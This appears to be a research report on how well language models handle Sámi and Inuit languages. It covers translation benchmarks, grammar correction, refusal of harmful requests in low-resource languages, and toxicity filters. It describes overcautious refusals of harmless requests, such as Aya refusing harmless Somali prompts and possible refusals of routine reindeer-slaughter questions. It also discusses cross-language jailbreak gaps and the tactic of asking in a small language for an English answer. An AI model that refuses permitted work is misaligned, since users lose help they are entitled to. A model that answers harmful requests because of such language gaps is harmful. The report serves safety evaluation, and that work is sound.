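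This doesn't contradict the Finnish results, because the Tähetorn paper has no Sámi scores to compare with them. Its comparison with GPT-5.2 covers only Estonian paired with 12 large languages, and its test of low-resource languages includes 14 relatives of Estonian but no Sámi language. The training data includes seven Sámi languages (Northern, Inari, Southern, Skolt, Lule, Kildin and Pite), which makes Tähetorn one of the few models with any training in the smallest of them.

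The scores for those 14 vary widely within one model. Translating from Estonian, Tähetorn scored 47.5 on chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words, into Võro, a close relative spoken in southern Estonia. It scored 16.0 into Kazym Khanty, a language of western Siberia. Translation from a small language into a large one averaged 46.1, while the reverse averaged 35.5. The Sámi languages are much further from Estonian than Võro is, so the Võro score is probably too optimistic a guide to performance in them. A model's list of supported languages is an even poorer guide. TranslateGemma, which Google trained on both Finnish and Northern Sámi, did no better than ordinary Gemma 3 in most of the Finnish tests.

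### Northern Sámi at WMT26

In 2026, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) added English to Northern Sámi to its yearly comparison of translation systems. The task description (WMT, 2026) lists 23 language pairs, none of which includes an Inuit language. WMT promises human evaluation of all the main entries except broken ones, which should provide the best evidence so far on how well strong models write Northern Sámi.

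The human ratings exist, but apparently nobody has published an analysis of them for Sámi. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) uses the released data, which has 102,060 rated items on 48 systems from 23 rating campaigns. The number of campaigns matches the 23 language pairs, so the data probably includes the Sámi ratings. WMT also lists Northern Sámi in its separate contest for automatic metrics, which are compared against the human ratings. But *In the Blind* analyses only 16 pairs, and Sámi isn't one of them. Anyone with the released files could probably calculate the missing scores.

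For now, the closest thing to a result is a set of grades assigned by a language model. In *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe Lumen, a 14-billion-parameter model entered by the Chinese company Alibaba. They had another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, grade Lumen's translations from 1 to 5 and counted a 4 or 5 as a pass.

| From English into | Mean quality | Pass rate |
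|---|---|---|
| German | 4.92 | 97.7% |
| Icelandic | 4.79 | 93.6% |
| Estonian | 4.65 | 90.8% |
| Ligurian | 4.44 | 76.8% |
| Ladin | 4.24 | 69.7% |
| Northern Sámi | 4.12 | 71.7% |

Northern Sámi's mean score of 4.12 was the lowest of all 23 pairs, but it would still be remarkable for a language in which most open models could hardly produce a sentence. There is good reason to distrust the score, because the same DeepSeek model also graded Lumen's practice translations during training, so Lumen learned to produce translations that this model scores highly. If the judge reads Sámi poorly, it will also miss wrong endings. Sámi's last place is more believable than the score itself, because it is hard to see why a weak judge would mark Sámi especially low.

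Lumen scored 4.97 for following instructions in Sámi, such as keeping to a glossary or a formal tone. This doesn't make up for its lower quality score, because a translation can have the right format and tone, use Sámi-looking words, and still have the wrong meaning.

*Hy-MT3* (2026), from the Chinese company Tencent, compares its models with GPT-6.1-Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and other recent systems on the WMT26 texts, but it excludes Ligurian, Ladin and Northern Sámi. It also reports that the score of Tencent's largest model on translation between English and 64 lower-resource languages rose from 67.75 to 92.74 out of 100 in one generation. No Sámi or Inuit language is among the 64, so it is unknown whether translation for them improved as much.

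People who build automatic metrics have the same difficulty with Sámi. *Pterodactyl* (2026), an entry in the metrics contest, has no Sámi speakers among its authors. It took 2,000 Sámi segments, treated 1,000 as perfect and damaged the other 1,000 by dropping words, adding random ones and changing the punctuation. The paper calls the resulting data "nowhere near equivalent" to real test data. A program that can spot a random extra word may still miss a wrong ending, such as *viesustat* in place of *viesustan*.

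Even in better-resourced languages, automatic scores can be badly wrong. Kanojia and colleagues used these scores to choose the best of up to 26 translations for each document, and found that some of the chosen translations were in the wrong language. Of 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. Each affected language has a neighbor with far more training text, as Northern Sámi has in Norwegian, Swedish and Finnish. Human raters also ranked the models differently from the metrics. TranslateGemma's output did best on the main metric, but people gave the TranslateGemma translations chosen by that metric an average of 54 out of 100, compared with about 80 for those from GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

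### Correcting grammar

Translation scores mix several skills, while a grammar test is narrower. A 2025 test compared ChatGPT with GramDivvun, a Sámi grammar checker based on rules written by linguists. Each had to find the errors in 100 Sámi sentences. Precision is the share of a program's corrections that are right, and recall is the share of real errors that it corrects.

| Program | Precision | Recall |
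|---|---|---|
| GramDivvun | 58% | 60% |
| ChatGPT | 17% | 13% |

At these rates, in a text with 100 errors, GramDivvun would fix 60 and make about 43 wrong corrections. ChatGPT would fix 13 and make about 63 wrong ones, probably leaving the text worse than before. A writer who accepted all of GramDivvun's suggestions would also introduce a fair number of mistakes.

The test had only a hundred sentences. If they contained about 100 errors, chance could move GramDivvun's recall by some ten percentage points and ChatGPT's by about seven, which is far too little to explain the 47-point gap between them. The scoring may have been a bit unfair to ChatGPT, since chatbots tend to rephrase, and an acceptable rewrite can count as a wrong correction. A larger problem is that models have changed a lot since 2025, and nobody seems to have published a rerun with a newer one. The result is therefore good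 evidence that ChatGPT's Sámi grammar was poor at the time, but it reveals little about the chatbots of late 2026.

A rerun would take little work, since the sentences and the comparison program already exist. Adding sentences without errors would make it more informative, because users can learn incorrect Sámi from a chatbot that "corrects" sentences that were already right.

### What continued pretraining gains

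Fine-tuning on sentence pairs teaches a model to translate. Continued pretraining, which trains an existing model on more ordinary text in the new language, can improve everything the model does in that language. It also needs no translations, so it suits languages that have more ordinary text than paired text.

*Small Languages, Big Models* describes NorMistral-11B, the best-known example for Northern Sámi. Its developers took a Mistral model and trained it further on Norwegian and Northern Sámi. They first replaced the tokeniser with one suited to these languages, then trained only the parts of the model that represent the new tokens, and finally trained the whole model. The order matters because the original model has not learned to use the new tokens, and training everything at once could damage its existing abilities. The new tokeniser reduced the computation needed to process text,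 and the method improved results in the target languages. However, most of the new text was Norwegian, so these results are stronger evidence for Norwegian than for Sámi.

Paul and colleagues compared ways of adding Sámi to models of about seven billion parameters. Models of the kind used in chatbots did better when trained on one language after another than when trained on a mixture. Training that included other languages with similar content generally worked better than training from scratch, as one would expect with so little Sámi text.

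Lumen also had continued pretraining, on text chosen to cover all 23 WMT26 pairs with extra weight on the small languages. After this and the first round of fine-tuning, its mean quality grade rose from 1.09 to 4.23 out of 5, and later steps brought it to 4.71. Much of the first rise may have come from learning to follow instructions, because the starting model had no instruction training and would have failed to follow a translation request in any language. The grades also combine all the pairs. To learn what the Sámi text contributed, Wang and colleagues would have to train a second Lumen without it and compare the Sámi scores.

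The results suggest that training on a modest amount of good Sámi text can make a useless model passable, at least for the kind of text it trained on. They don't show that the model also improves on medicine, law or slang, which matter more for safety than parliamentary or university prose. They also cover only Northern Sámi, and Skolt and Kildin Sámi don't have as much text to train on.

### Reading and writing are different risks

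MADLAD-400 translated much better from Sámi into Finnish than from Finnish into Sámi, both before and after fine-tuning. Part of the difference is that the model was trained on far more Finnish and writes it better, and BLEU scores in different target languages aren't strictly comparable. But a model can't translate a Sámi sentence correctly without some grasp of it, so the fine-tuned model, which scored 42 BLEU points into Finnish, understood a good deal. It scored 28 into Sámi, so it would express much less of the same content correctly.

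A model has to recognise what a person is asking for before its safety training can make it refuse a harmful request. Poor writing ability in the language gives little protection, because someone with bad intent can ask in Inuktitut and tell the model to answer in English. The most worrying case is therefore a model that reads a language well enough to follow a harmful request but not well enough for the request to trigger a refusal. This is an inference from how the models work, not a test result.

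For speakers, writing matters as much as reading, because a chatbot can garble an otherwise correct answer. Leaving out the negative suffix *-nngit-*, for example, turns "I can't help with that" into an offer to help. If the chatbot misreads the question, it may give a fluent and correct answer to a different one, which is harder for the user to notice than broken grammar.

WMT26 tested translation into Sámi but not out of it. Translation into a Sámi language is a reasonable test of writing but a poor test of reading, because the source text is in a language the model already handles well. A developer who wants to know whether a chatbot will recognise a dangerous request in Northern Sámi needs results for translation from Northern Sámi.

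## Whether models refuse harmful requests

Models refuse far fewer harmful requests in low-resource languages than in English, but many of the answers they give instead are useless. The risk is probably greatest when a model is fairly fluent in a language but still refuses fewer harmful requests in it than in English. This may be true of the best chatbots in Greenlandic.

Conclusions about whether models refuse harmful requests in Arctic indigenous languages are inferences, because the measurements come from other languages, mostly African ones. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviews 43 studies whose datasets cover 111 languages. Fewer than 11 percent of the datasets include any language from the Uralic family, to which Sámi belongs. The review's list of language families has no entry for the Inuit languages.

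### How a refusal can fail

To refuse a harmful request for the right reason, a model has to understand the request and recognise it as harmful, and that recognition has to be strong enough to trigger a refusal. Safety training is mostly in English, so a model that understands a harmful request in Northern Sámi may still not refuse it, either because it doesn't connect the Sámi words with the harm or because the connection is too weak.

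A user can't tell whether the connection is missing or only weak, because the model answers the harmful request either way. The difference matters to developers, because strengthening a weak connection is easier than creating a new one. Researchers have therefore studied what happens inside the models.

### The shared refusal signal

Inside a model, each token becomes a long list of numbers, which the model updates in successive steps called layers. Researchers average these numbers over many harmful requests and over many harmless ones, then subtract:

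refusal direction = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

A model is more likely to refuse a request the further its internal representation of that request lies along a "refusal direction". Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, calculated this direction from English requests and tested its effect in 13 other languages. Removing it largely eliminated refusals in every language where the models normally refuse, and strengthening it made them refuse more. Directions calculated from German, Chinese and Thai requests had much the same effect. A model apparently doesn't need to learn refusal separately for each language it knows well.

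A refusal signal shared across languages can still be too weak to make a model refuse. Wang and colleagues gave three open models 572 machine-translated harmful requests in each language. The table shows the percentage of requests each model failed to refuse.

| Model | English | German | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9 | 3.5 | 29.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6 | 13.5 | 23.4 | 74.0 |
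| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4 | 1.4 | 7.9 | 56.6 |

A large number of speakers doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse harmful requests. Yoruba, a West African language, has 47 million speakers, but strengthening the English signal in Gemma only reduced the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse in Yoruba to 28 percent. In most other languages, that share fell to zero.

Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to how the model represents requests internally. Harmful and harmless requests form two clearly separate groups in English, but the groups lie closer together in other languages. Their measurements only partly support this explanation. Llama's separation score was higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German (0.22), yet it refused nearly everything in German. They warn that their findings may not extend to languages with extremely little data, which would include all the Sámi and Inuit languages.

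Two later studies seem to contradict each other about how much of the signal remains outside English. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) tested Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in models with seven to eight billion parameters. It measured how far apart harmful and harmless requests lie along the English refusal direction, as a percentage of the distance in English. The figure was below 10 percent in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language listed, and 27 percent for Swahili in Llama.

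*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) reached a more hopeful result with 23 languages. The models refused 87.9 percent of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages and 43.9 percent in six low-resource ones. But in most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request still scored higher on the signal than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85 percent of the time.

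Both results can be true at once. Suppose that in English, harmful requests average 10 on the signal, harmless ones average 0, and the model refuses anything above 6. In another language, harmful requests average 3 and harmless ones 1. The gap is only 20 percent as large as in English, and the model refuses almost nothing, but it still ranks harmful requests higher. A lower threshold for that language would restore many of the refusals.

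This doesn't reconcile all the results. In half of their 12 combinations, Oppong and colleagues found that literally translated harmful requests scored slightly lower than harmless ones, a problem that changing the threshold can't fix. One of these combinations was Amharic in Llama, where Aziz and colleagues could still distinguish the two kinds of request. The two teams may have reached different results because they used different requests and measured the signal at different layers.

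*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) gives some support to the second explanation. In Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, the refusal signal most resembled the English one at a later layer than the one usually measured, and in Tajik at an earlier one. The study's model, Qwen2.5 14B, failed to refuse 5 percent of harmful requests in English, 25 percent in Belarusian, 88 percent in Bashkir and 92 percent in Tajik. Strengthening the English signal lowered the failure rate to 1 percent in Belarusian, but only to 41 percent in Bashkir and 43 percent in Tajik.

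Belarusian probably benefits from its closeness to Russian, which has vast amounts of text. Northern Sámi is much less close to Finnish, and Greenlandic has no relative with a large amount of text. Bashkir may therefore be a better guide to the Arctic languages, especially Sakha, which is also Turkic. The Bashkir figure is uncertain because Ivanova used machine translations, was least confident in checking the Bashkir ones, and counted every answer that was not a refusal as compliance, even nonsense.

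### What models do instead of refusing

The clearest breakdown of such answers is for Somali. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) paired 100 harmful requests from two established English test sets with Somali translations, which Dahir, a native speaker, checked. Four open models, all small enough to run on a personal computer, answered both versions under the same English instruction to be "helpful, harmless, and honest". Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then sorted nearly all the answers into refusals, compliance and unclear output, which included answers that were in the wrong language, off topic or meaningless.

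| Model | English: refused | English: complied | Somali: refused | Somali: complied | Somali: unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 0 | 7 | 12 | 81 |
| Aya 23 8B | 83 | 17 | 5 | 4 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96 | 4 | 25 | 4 | 71 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 0 | 60 | 10 | 30 |

Across the four models, refusals fell from 379 of 400 in English to 97 of 400 in Somali. Harmful answers rose only from 21 to 30, and most of the lost refusals turned into unclear output. Llama's refusal rate was 93 percentage points lower in Somali than in English. Unkad Labs' *SomaliBench* leaderboard still lists an earlier figure of 97 percent for Llama's English refusals.

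Even the count of 30 harmful answers overstates the danger. Dahir read them and found only nine coherent passages written mainly in Somali, all from Gemma. The rest were short assertions, mixtures of Somali and computer code, or broken and repetitive text. Gemma had the best Somali of the four models and also refused harmful requests most often. It gave helpful answers to 32 percent of 50 harmless Somali requests, compared with 2 percent or less for the others.

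The gap is too large to be chance, but its exact size is less certain. The models' safety training may have included the English requests, which come from well-known test sets, but almost certainly not the Somali versions. Three of the four models also ran in compressed form, which may weaken a model's Somali more than its English. Only Dahir checked the translations and the grading.

Researchers disagree about how to count a useless answer. Dahir treats it as a separate category, while Ivanova counts it as harmful. *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety test for African languages, instructs graders to rate an incoherent answer as low safety even if it contains nothing harmful. That makes sense when a user in distress needs a proper reply, but it exaggerates how much help a criminal would get. A refusal rate from one study therefore isn't directly comparable with a harm rate from another.

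### Larger models

The most informative test of commercial models is *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), which has 986 requests per language in seven African languages, each with more than 10 million speakers. People corrected the machine translations. The grading distinguishes harmful answers, refusals and "deflections", which neither help nor refuse and often come from a misunderstanding. The table gives percentages for English and the average of six of the African languages.

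| Model | Harmful: English | Harmful: African | Refused: English | Refused: African | Deflected: English | Deflected: African |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8 | 9.3 | 90.7 | 83.1 | 3.5 | 7.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9 | 7.5 | 80.7 | 79.9 | 8.4 | 12.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9 | 32.6 | 81.0 | 43.4 | 5.0 | 24.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1 | 2.4 | 76.0 | 53.6 | 21.9 | 44.0 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 11.4 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 61.1 | 5.6 | 20.4 |

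Opus 4.8 refused about as often in the African languages as in English and gave fewer harmful answers. Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model from the same company, did much worse. It gave harmful answers to 58 percent of directly translated requests in Yoruba, compared with 2 percent in English. These figures are approximate because the model that graded the answers often disagreed with human readers. The difference between the models matters to a municipality or school buying a chatbot, which may run on the cheaper one.

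One part of TukaBench adapts requests by replacing Western names, places and institutions with African ones. Akinode and colleagues conclude that this cultural grounding makes models more vulnerable. In the seven African languages, GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to about 3 percent of the direct translations and 11 percent of the adapted requests. But the adapted requests also raised the rate in English, from 1 to 7 percent, so much of the effect comes from the content of the requests, which the adaptation made richer and more specific. A test for Greenland would still need local content, because translated American requests would probably make a model look safer than it is.

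Other tests of larger models had mixed results. *LSR* (2026), which framed requests as a native speaker might, found that refusal rates fell from about 90 percent in English to between 35 and 55 percent in four West African languages. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) found that the language of a single request affected how often answers were irrelevant, but had no statistically significant effect on how often they were harmful. The latter result was borderline (p = 0.089), and every model gave the fewest harmful answers in English, so a small effect is plausible.

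Models can also fail to refuse harmful requests in widely spoken languages. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), at least one of the two tested models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili when testers tried to get around its safeguards. The two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in Kiswahili, so one model's result is a poor guide to another's.

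Developers publish their own results in system cards, which are reports on the testing of a new model. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76 percent of single harmful requests, but the company ran these tests only in English. For Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, it tested Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian and found minimal differences between them. Anthropic again reports high rates of harmless responses for the later Claude Opus 5. All seven languages tested for Mythos Preview have tens of millions of speakers, so similar results across them are very weak evidence of how a model responds in a language with 57,000 speakers.

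### When better language ability raises the risk

The results make more sense when one separates understanding, refusal and the quality of the answer. Let *u* be the chance that the model understands a harmful request, *r* the chance that it refuses a request it has understood, and *g* the chance that an answer it gives is usable. Then:

harm = u × (1 − r) × g

The three cases in the table use invented values for illustration. The refusal rate is u × r because, in this simplified calculation, a language model can refuse a request only if it has understood it.

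| Case | u | r | g | Harm | Refusal rate | Refusal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.03 | 97% | none |
| Partly learned language | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.34 | 24% | 73 points |
| Barely known language | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.5% | 96.5 points |

The language the model can barely use has the largest refusal gap but the least harm, so ranking languages by refusal gap alone would prioritize the one where harm is lowest.

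The Somali results allow a rough check with real numbers. Suppose the models understood exactly the requests to which they gave a clear answer. Gemma then understood 70 of 100 requests, refused 60 and wrote nine coherent answers to the other ten. That gives *u* = 0.70, *r* = 0.86 and *g* = 0.9, for a harm of 0.09. Llama understood 19, refused 7 and wrote nothing coherent in Somali, so its harm is zero despite a much lower *r*. The assumption is crude because a model may understand a request but be unable to write an answer.

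Measuring *u* directly is also hard. The small models in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) could state the goal of 99.2 percent of English requests, but only 10 to 48 percent in four lower-resource languages. Their rate of harmful answers fell much less, from 64.3 to 52.7 percent on average. If *u* were below 0.5, that rate could not exceed 50 percent, so the models presumably understood enough of some requests to do harm without being able to state the goal. A model that fails a comprehension test in a language may therefore still give harmful answers in it.

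The next table shows what would happen as a model improves if *u* and *g* both equaled one ability score, *a*. The middle column assumes that refusal improves in step with ability (r = 0.97a), and the last column assumes that it lags behind (r = 0.97a³). These figures are again illustrative.

| Ability *a* | Harm if refusal keeps pace | Harm if refusal lags |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
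| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 1.0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Harm rises and then falls in both columns. It rises even when refusals improve at the same pace as the model's language skills, because understanding and writing are multiplied together. To move from the barely known case to the understanding and writing of the partly learned one without increasing harm, a developer would have to raise *r* from 0.05 to 0.98.

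As models understand a language better, their harmful answers can rise or fall. Between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, deflections on one set of Amharic requests in TukaBench fell from 50 to 27 percent, while harmful answers rose from 13 to 18 percent. Akinode and colleagues suggest that better comprehension turned some deflections into harmful answers. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, however, deflections in the African languages fell from 44 to 16 to 8 percent, and harmful answers fell from 38 to 24 to 9 percent. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) likewise found that Gemini 2.0 Flash understood Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin well and gave few harmful answers in either.

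So a developer can avoid the rise in harm by improving safety training and language ability together. The rise is more likely when someone adds a language to an existing model through continued pretraining. Ordinary Northern Sámi text raises *u* and *g*, but it contains hardly any examples of refusing a dangerous request. Whether the refusals the model learned in English carry over then depends on the shared signal.

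### Where Northern Sámi, Greenlandic and Inuktitut may lie

Northern Sámi is probably still close to the barely known case for most open models. Several of the models that Sälevä and Lignos tested could hardly translate it in either direction. Models with extra training in the language are closer to the middle case. A chatbot built on one of them should be tested on whether it refuses harmful requests in Northern Sámi before a school or municipality adopts it, even if the original model did well in English.

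Large commercial models have probably progressed furthest in Greenlandic. Observers in Greenland already described ChatGPT's translations as good in late 2024, which suggests a high *u* and a fairly high *g*. The African results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 suggest that *r* could be high as well, but they are probably too optimistic for Greenlandic. Aziz and colleagues call a language low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1 percent of Common Crawl, and Greenlandic's share is less than a hundredth of that. If *u* is 0.9, *g* is 0.8 and *r* is between 0.3 and 0.95, harm lies between 0.04 and 0.50, a range too wide to be of much use without a measurement of *r*.

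Models' responses to harmful requests in Inuktitut are harder to predict, and may depend on whether the request is written in syllabics or Latin letters. In TukaBench, models deflected much more often in Amharic than in Hausa, though the two languages have similar amounts of digital text. Akinode and colleagues suspect the cause is Amharic's Ethiopic script, which tokenisers split inefficiently. Tokenisers also split syllabics inefficiently, so a model may fail to understand a harmful request in syllabics that it would understand, and perhaps answer, in Latin letters.

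In Greenland, the most discussed harm is disinformation. *As AI makes Arctic languages accessible, fears of disinformation rise* (Ellekrog, 2024) describes a study of 64 Facebook pages and 43 groups, mainly in Greenlandic. The researchers looked for links to known sources of disinformation, for posts that spread unusually fast and for suspicious discussions of foreign policy, and found no sign of a campaign by a foreign state. They intended this as a baseline for later studies. One of them, Rasmus Leander Nielsen, had heard similar worries about Inuktitut from colleagues in Nunavut and from Sámi representatives.

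The study did not examine ordinary fraud, where a lack of refusals might matter sooner. Its co-author Signe Ravn-Højgaard told Ellekrog that people who read Danish or English have had years to learn to distrust scam emails, while convincing scams in Greenlandic are new. But scammers could also use translation tools to turn Danish scams into Greenlandic, so a chatbot that refused to write them in Greenlandic would block only one way to make them.

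### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refused every request in Inuktitut would have a perfect refusal rate and be no use to anyone. Aziz and colleagues therefore also report a measure they call selectivity:

selectivity = refusal rate for harmful requests − refusal rate for harmless requests

In their six low-resource languages, the models refused 43.9 percent of harmful requests and 9.8 percent of harmless ones, a difference (selectivity) of 34 points. Selectivity varied much more in Dahir's Somali results, from 56 points for Gemma to −29 for Aya, which refused 5 percent of harmful requests and 34 percent of harmless ones. Aya's refusals in Somali apparently had little to do with harm. Dahir graded the answers to harmless requests by hand and used Claude to grade most of the answers to harmful ones, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but this can hardly explain such a large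 difference.

Selectivity also shows whether a repair works. Aziz and colleagues built a small program that reads the shared signal, classifies a request as harmful or harmless, and then strengthens or weakens the model's tendency to refuse. They set its threshold with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each language and reached an average selectivity of 54.5 points. Two existing methods reached 33.6 and 6.8 points, and the second scored so low because it refused many harmless requests. Sixty-four examples can be collected even for Inari Sámi. However, the method requires access to the model's internals, and it fails if the model can't distinguish harmful from harmless requests in the language.

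Needless refusals are mostly a problem in small models. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model refused 61.6 percent of the harmless Punjabi requests, while GPT-4o and Grok 3 had the lowest rates. *HealMed* (2026) found that GPT-4o refused 0.44 percent of medical questions across nine languages and 2 percent in Zulu (8 of 400). GPT-5.4 refused 0.06 percent overall, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The study counted only explicit refusals, not confused answers that failed to help the patient.

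Models could needlessly refuse questions about hunting and herding in the Arctic, where rifles, knives and slaughter are part of ordinary work. Tests written elsewhere would miss these refusals. If someone asks in English how to slaughter a reindeer, the rest of the question makes the purpose clear, but a model with weak Northern Sámi may refuse because it recognises little more than the words for "knife" and "kill".

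## Whether toxicity filters recognise abuse

Most of the leading toxicity filters don't list any Sámi or Inuit language as supported. Filters are also likely to miss much of the abuse that Sámi people receive in Norwegian, because it often contains no slur. Stricter settings would catch more abuse but also flag many more harmless messages.

### Where the filters act

Toxicity filters screen training text, user requests and model answers. Users can tell that something went wrong when a filter wrongly blocks their request, but nobody notices when one wrongly removes a page from the training text.

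A filter on answers can partly make up for a weak filter on requests. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3, a filter from Meta, caught 29 percent of the toxic requests in one multilingual test set but 64 percent of the harmful answers. If someone writes in Inuktitut and asks for an answer in English, an English filter can still check the answer. But if the answer is in Greenlandic, such as insults to post on Facebook, the filter on answers has to work in Greenlandic.

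### Which languages the filters list

*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, compares its own filters with ten others and lists the languages each one covers. The table shows some of these filters, along with OmniTOX, a classifier described in *Omnilingual MT* (2026).

| Filter | Languages | Sámi or Inuit languages listed |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | English | none |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 | English | none |
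| Llama Guard 3 | 8 | none |
| Nemotron Guard v3 | 9 | none |
| Qwen3Guard | 119 | apparently none |
| SingGuard-NSFA | 133 | Northern Sámi and Inuktitut |
| OmniTOX | about 1,600, of which 30 tested | no published result |

SingGuard-NSFA is designed to detect attacks on AI agents (chatbots that can also act, for example by deleting files), so even this filter doesn't cover abuse in Northern Sámi or Inuktitut. Its categories leave out violence and pornography. Its developers made the Northern Sámi examples with TranslateGemma, which did poorly at translating from Finnish into Northern Sámi.

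There are also few such examples. The developers translated each English example into Chinese and one other language. The other language was one of 11 large languages for half the examples and one of 120 smaller ones for the rest. If their quality checks removed the same share of examples in every language, the 935,405 training requests include about 1,300 in Northern Sámi, and the 63,431 test requests include about 88. A filter could get all 88 wrong with little effect on its overall score.

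### Word lists

The simplest filter compares each word with a list of toxic terms. *No Language Left Behind* (2022) describes such lists for 200 languages, apparently none of them Sámi or Inuit. Professional translators started from an English list and could add terms from their own culture. They could include several forms of a word but were told to keep to common ones. Half the lists have 143 entries or fewer.

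Filters that match text against a word list work poorly in Sámi because nouns take many forms. If a Northern Sámi list contained *beana*, "dog", as an insult, the filter would miss the plural, *beatnagat*, which doesn't contain the string *beana*. Skolt Sámi nouns have nearly 100 forms each, so a list of 143 nouns would need about 14,000 entries.

Filters that search for part of a word can flag harmless words. In Inuktitut, *anaq* means excrement. The *q* changes or disappears before many suffixes, so a filter has to search for *ana* to find all the forms. It will also flag *anaana*, "mother", and *anaanatsiaq*, "grandmother". A word list in Latin letters will find nothing in text written in syllabics, where *anaq* is ᐊᓇᖅ.

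Software can fix much of this. A simple program can convert syllabics to Latin letters. For several of these languages, linguists have also written programs that reduce a word to its root, so that *beatnagat* would match *beana*. Speakers would still have to choose the words on the list.

Even a well-made list can't tell how a writer uses a word. When people checked the word-list matches in translations from English for *SeamlessM4T* (2023), they found that 80 to 84 percent were false alarms. Such errors are especially costly in training data. Suppose a list wrongly matches one word in 1,000, and the developer drops every page with a match. The chance of losing a harmless page of *n* words is:

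P = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

That is 39 percent for a page of 500 words. Such losses are serious for a language with few pages, and most of the pages lost would be the longer ones.

Developers can catch the worst toxicity lists without reading the language. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022) excluded every language in which the list flagged more than 5 percent of the translations, because such lists were malformed. Developers could run the same check on an Inuktitut list before deleting any text it flags.

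### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from examples that people or other models have labelled abusive or harmless. It scores each message, and the developer chooses the score above which the filter acts. Because the classifier doesn't depend on exact words, it can recognise some abuse that no word list contains.

Labelled examples in Arctic languages are scarce, so developers hope that what a classifier learns in large languages carries over to smaller ones. *CREST* (2025) describes a filter for 100 languages trained on only 13. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) uses machine translation to cover 46 languages. OmniTOX converts each sentence into numbers meant to represent its meaning in any language, then classifies those numbers.

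OmniTOX's results show that some of this learning carries over. On average across the 30 tested languages, a randomly chosen toxic sentence had an 86 percent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where guessing would give 50 percent. A version trained only on English and Spanish still reached 82 percent. But the full version ranged from 66 to 97 percent depending on the language, and nobody has validated it in the other 1,570 or so. Its developers warn that the conversion into numbers may work less well for languages with little training text.

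*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) has the most useful comparison of filter types. It tested five filters in 11 languages: a word list, a toxicity classifier and three larger filters based on language models. One set of messages expressed hatred without slurs or swearing. The other was harmless but looked similar, for example because the writer quoted hate speech to condemn it. The table gives percentages for four of the filters.

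| Filter | English: harmless flagged | English: hate missed | Arabic: harmless flagged | Arabic: hate missed | Hindi in Latin letters: harmless flagged | Hindi in Latin letters: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 53 | 61 | 4 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Toxicity classifier | 52 | 42 | 44 | 52 | 58 | 19 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 26 | 9 | 29 | 63 | 20 | 77 |
| PolyGuard | 61 | 1 | 69 | 16 | 57 | 40 |

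The word list contained Hindi only in Devanagari, so it flagged nothing in Hindi written with Latin letters. Its false alarm rate was therefore zero, which would be misleading if reported alone. A word list in only one of Inuktitut's two scripts could likewise miss abuse written in the other. A trained classifier could also fail if its vocabulary has no syllabics, because it may replace every syllabic character with the same "unknown" symbol and so be unable to distinguish a threat from a greeting.

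Whether a filter lists a language as supported is a poor guide to how well it works in that language. PolyGuard's training data included Arabic and Hindi, yet in both languages it ranked hateful messages above harmless ones only slightly more often than chance. Larger models did much better than a small one in the other nine languages but hardly better in these two. The test messages were deliberately difficult, and the three larger filters are meant for checking requests to chatbots, so they should do better on ordinary requests. But a filter that struggles with Arabic and Hindi, which have hundreds of millions of speakers, is unlikely to do well in Greenlandic.

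Developers also have to set the threshold separately for each language. The toxicity classifier typically gave harmless messages a score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so a threshold of 0.5 was lenient in French and strict in Portuguese. The review by Krasnodębska and colleagues reports similar differences for Perspective API, a common tool for scoring toxicity. Setting a sensible threshold for Northern Sámi would require ordinary and abusive messages labelled by speakers of the language.

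### Translating first

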